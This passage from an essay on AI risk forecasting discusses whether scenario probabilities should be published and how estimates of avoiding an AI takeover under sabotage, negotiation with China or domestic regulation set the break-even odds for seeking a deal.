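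A forecast can also make its own prediction more likely to come true. If officials read that racing is inevitable, each may decide that holding back is pointless. A low published weight for Plan A could likewise discourage the people who would have to negotiate it. The AI Futures Project calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for", but a cautious politician might take the odds it gives as a reason to ignore the plan.

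This makes weights hard to score afterward. If the United States slows down, critics can argue that the race was never likely, and forecasters can reply that their warning worked. The AI Futures Project avoided part of the problem in *AI 2040* by not predicting the US government's choice. Someone forecasting a race could instead give its probability assuming officials do nothing new in response to the forecast.

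### The case for leaving weights out

These difficulties are one argument for leaving weights out, as the Centre for Future Generations and the British government did. Policymakers can still test policies against every future and look for one that works in all of them. Weights could hinder this, because an official who hears that a deal with China has a 3% chance may never prepare for it. A weight that its author changes within a month may not deserve that much influence.

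Some decisions do not need weights. Two people who put the chance of a deal with China at 3% and 20% could both think it worth a few billion dollars to develop devices for verifying a deal, because the devices would be so valuable if leaders wanted one and had no other way to check compliance.

Weights become unavoidable when preparing for one future makes another worse. A president deciding between sabotaging China's program and seeking a deal has to guess whether talks would succeed. Lifland gives sabotage a 50% chance of avoiding a takeover. Successful talks would raise the chance to 72%, but if they fail and the companies simply race, it is 25%. Seeking a deal is then the better choice only if the talks have at least a 53% chance of success. (This is the chance once Washington tries, so it can be much higher than the odds for Plan A, which include the chance that no president tries.)

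If failed talks led to strict domestic regulation instead of a race, Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 45%, and talks would need only a 19% chance of success to be the better choice. Both thresholds would be lower if they counted the deaths from a war that sabotage might start, and higher if they counted the time wasted by failed talks. Regulating American companies before approaching China, as the AI Futures Project now prefers, would put that fallback in place before the talks began.
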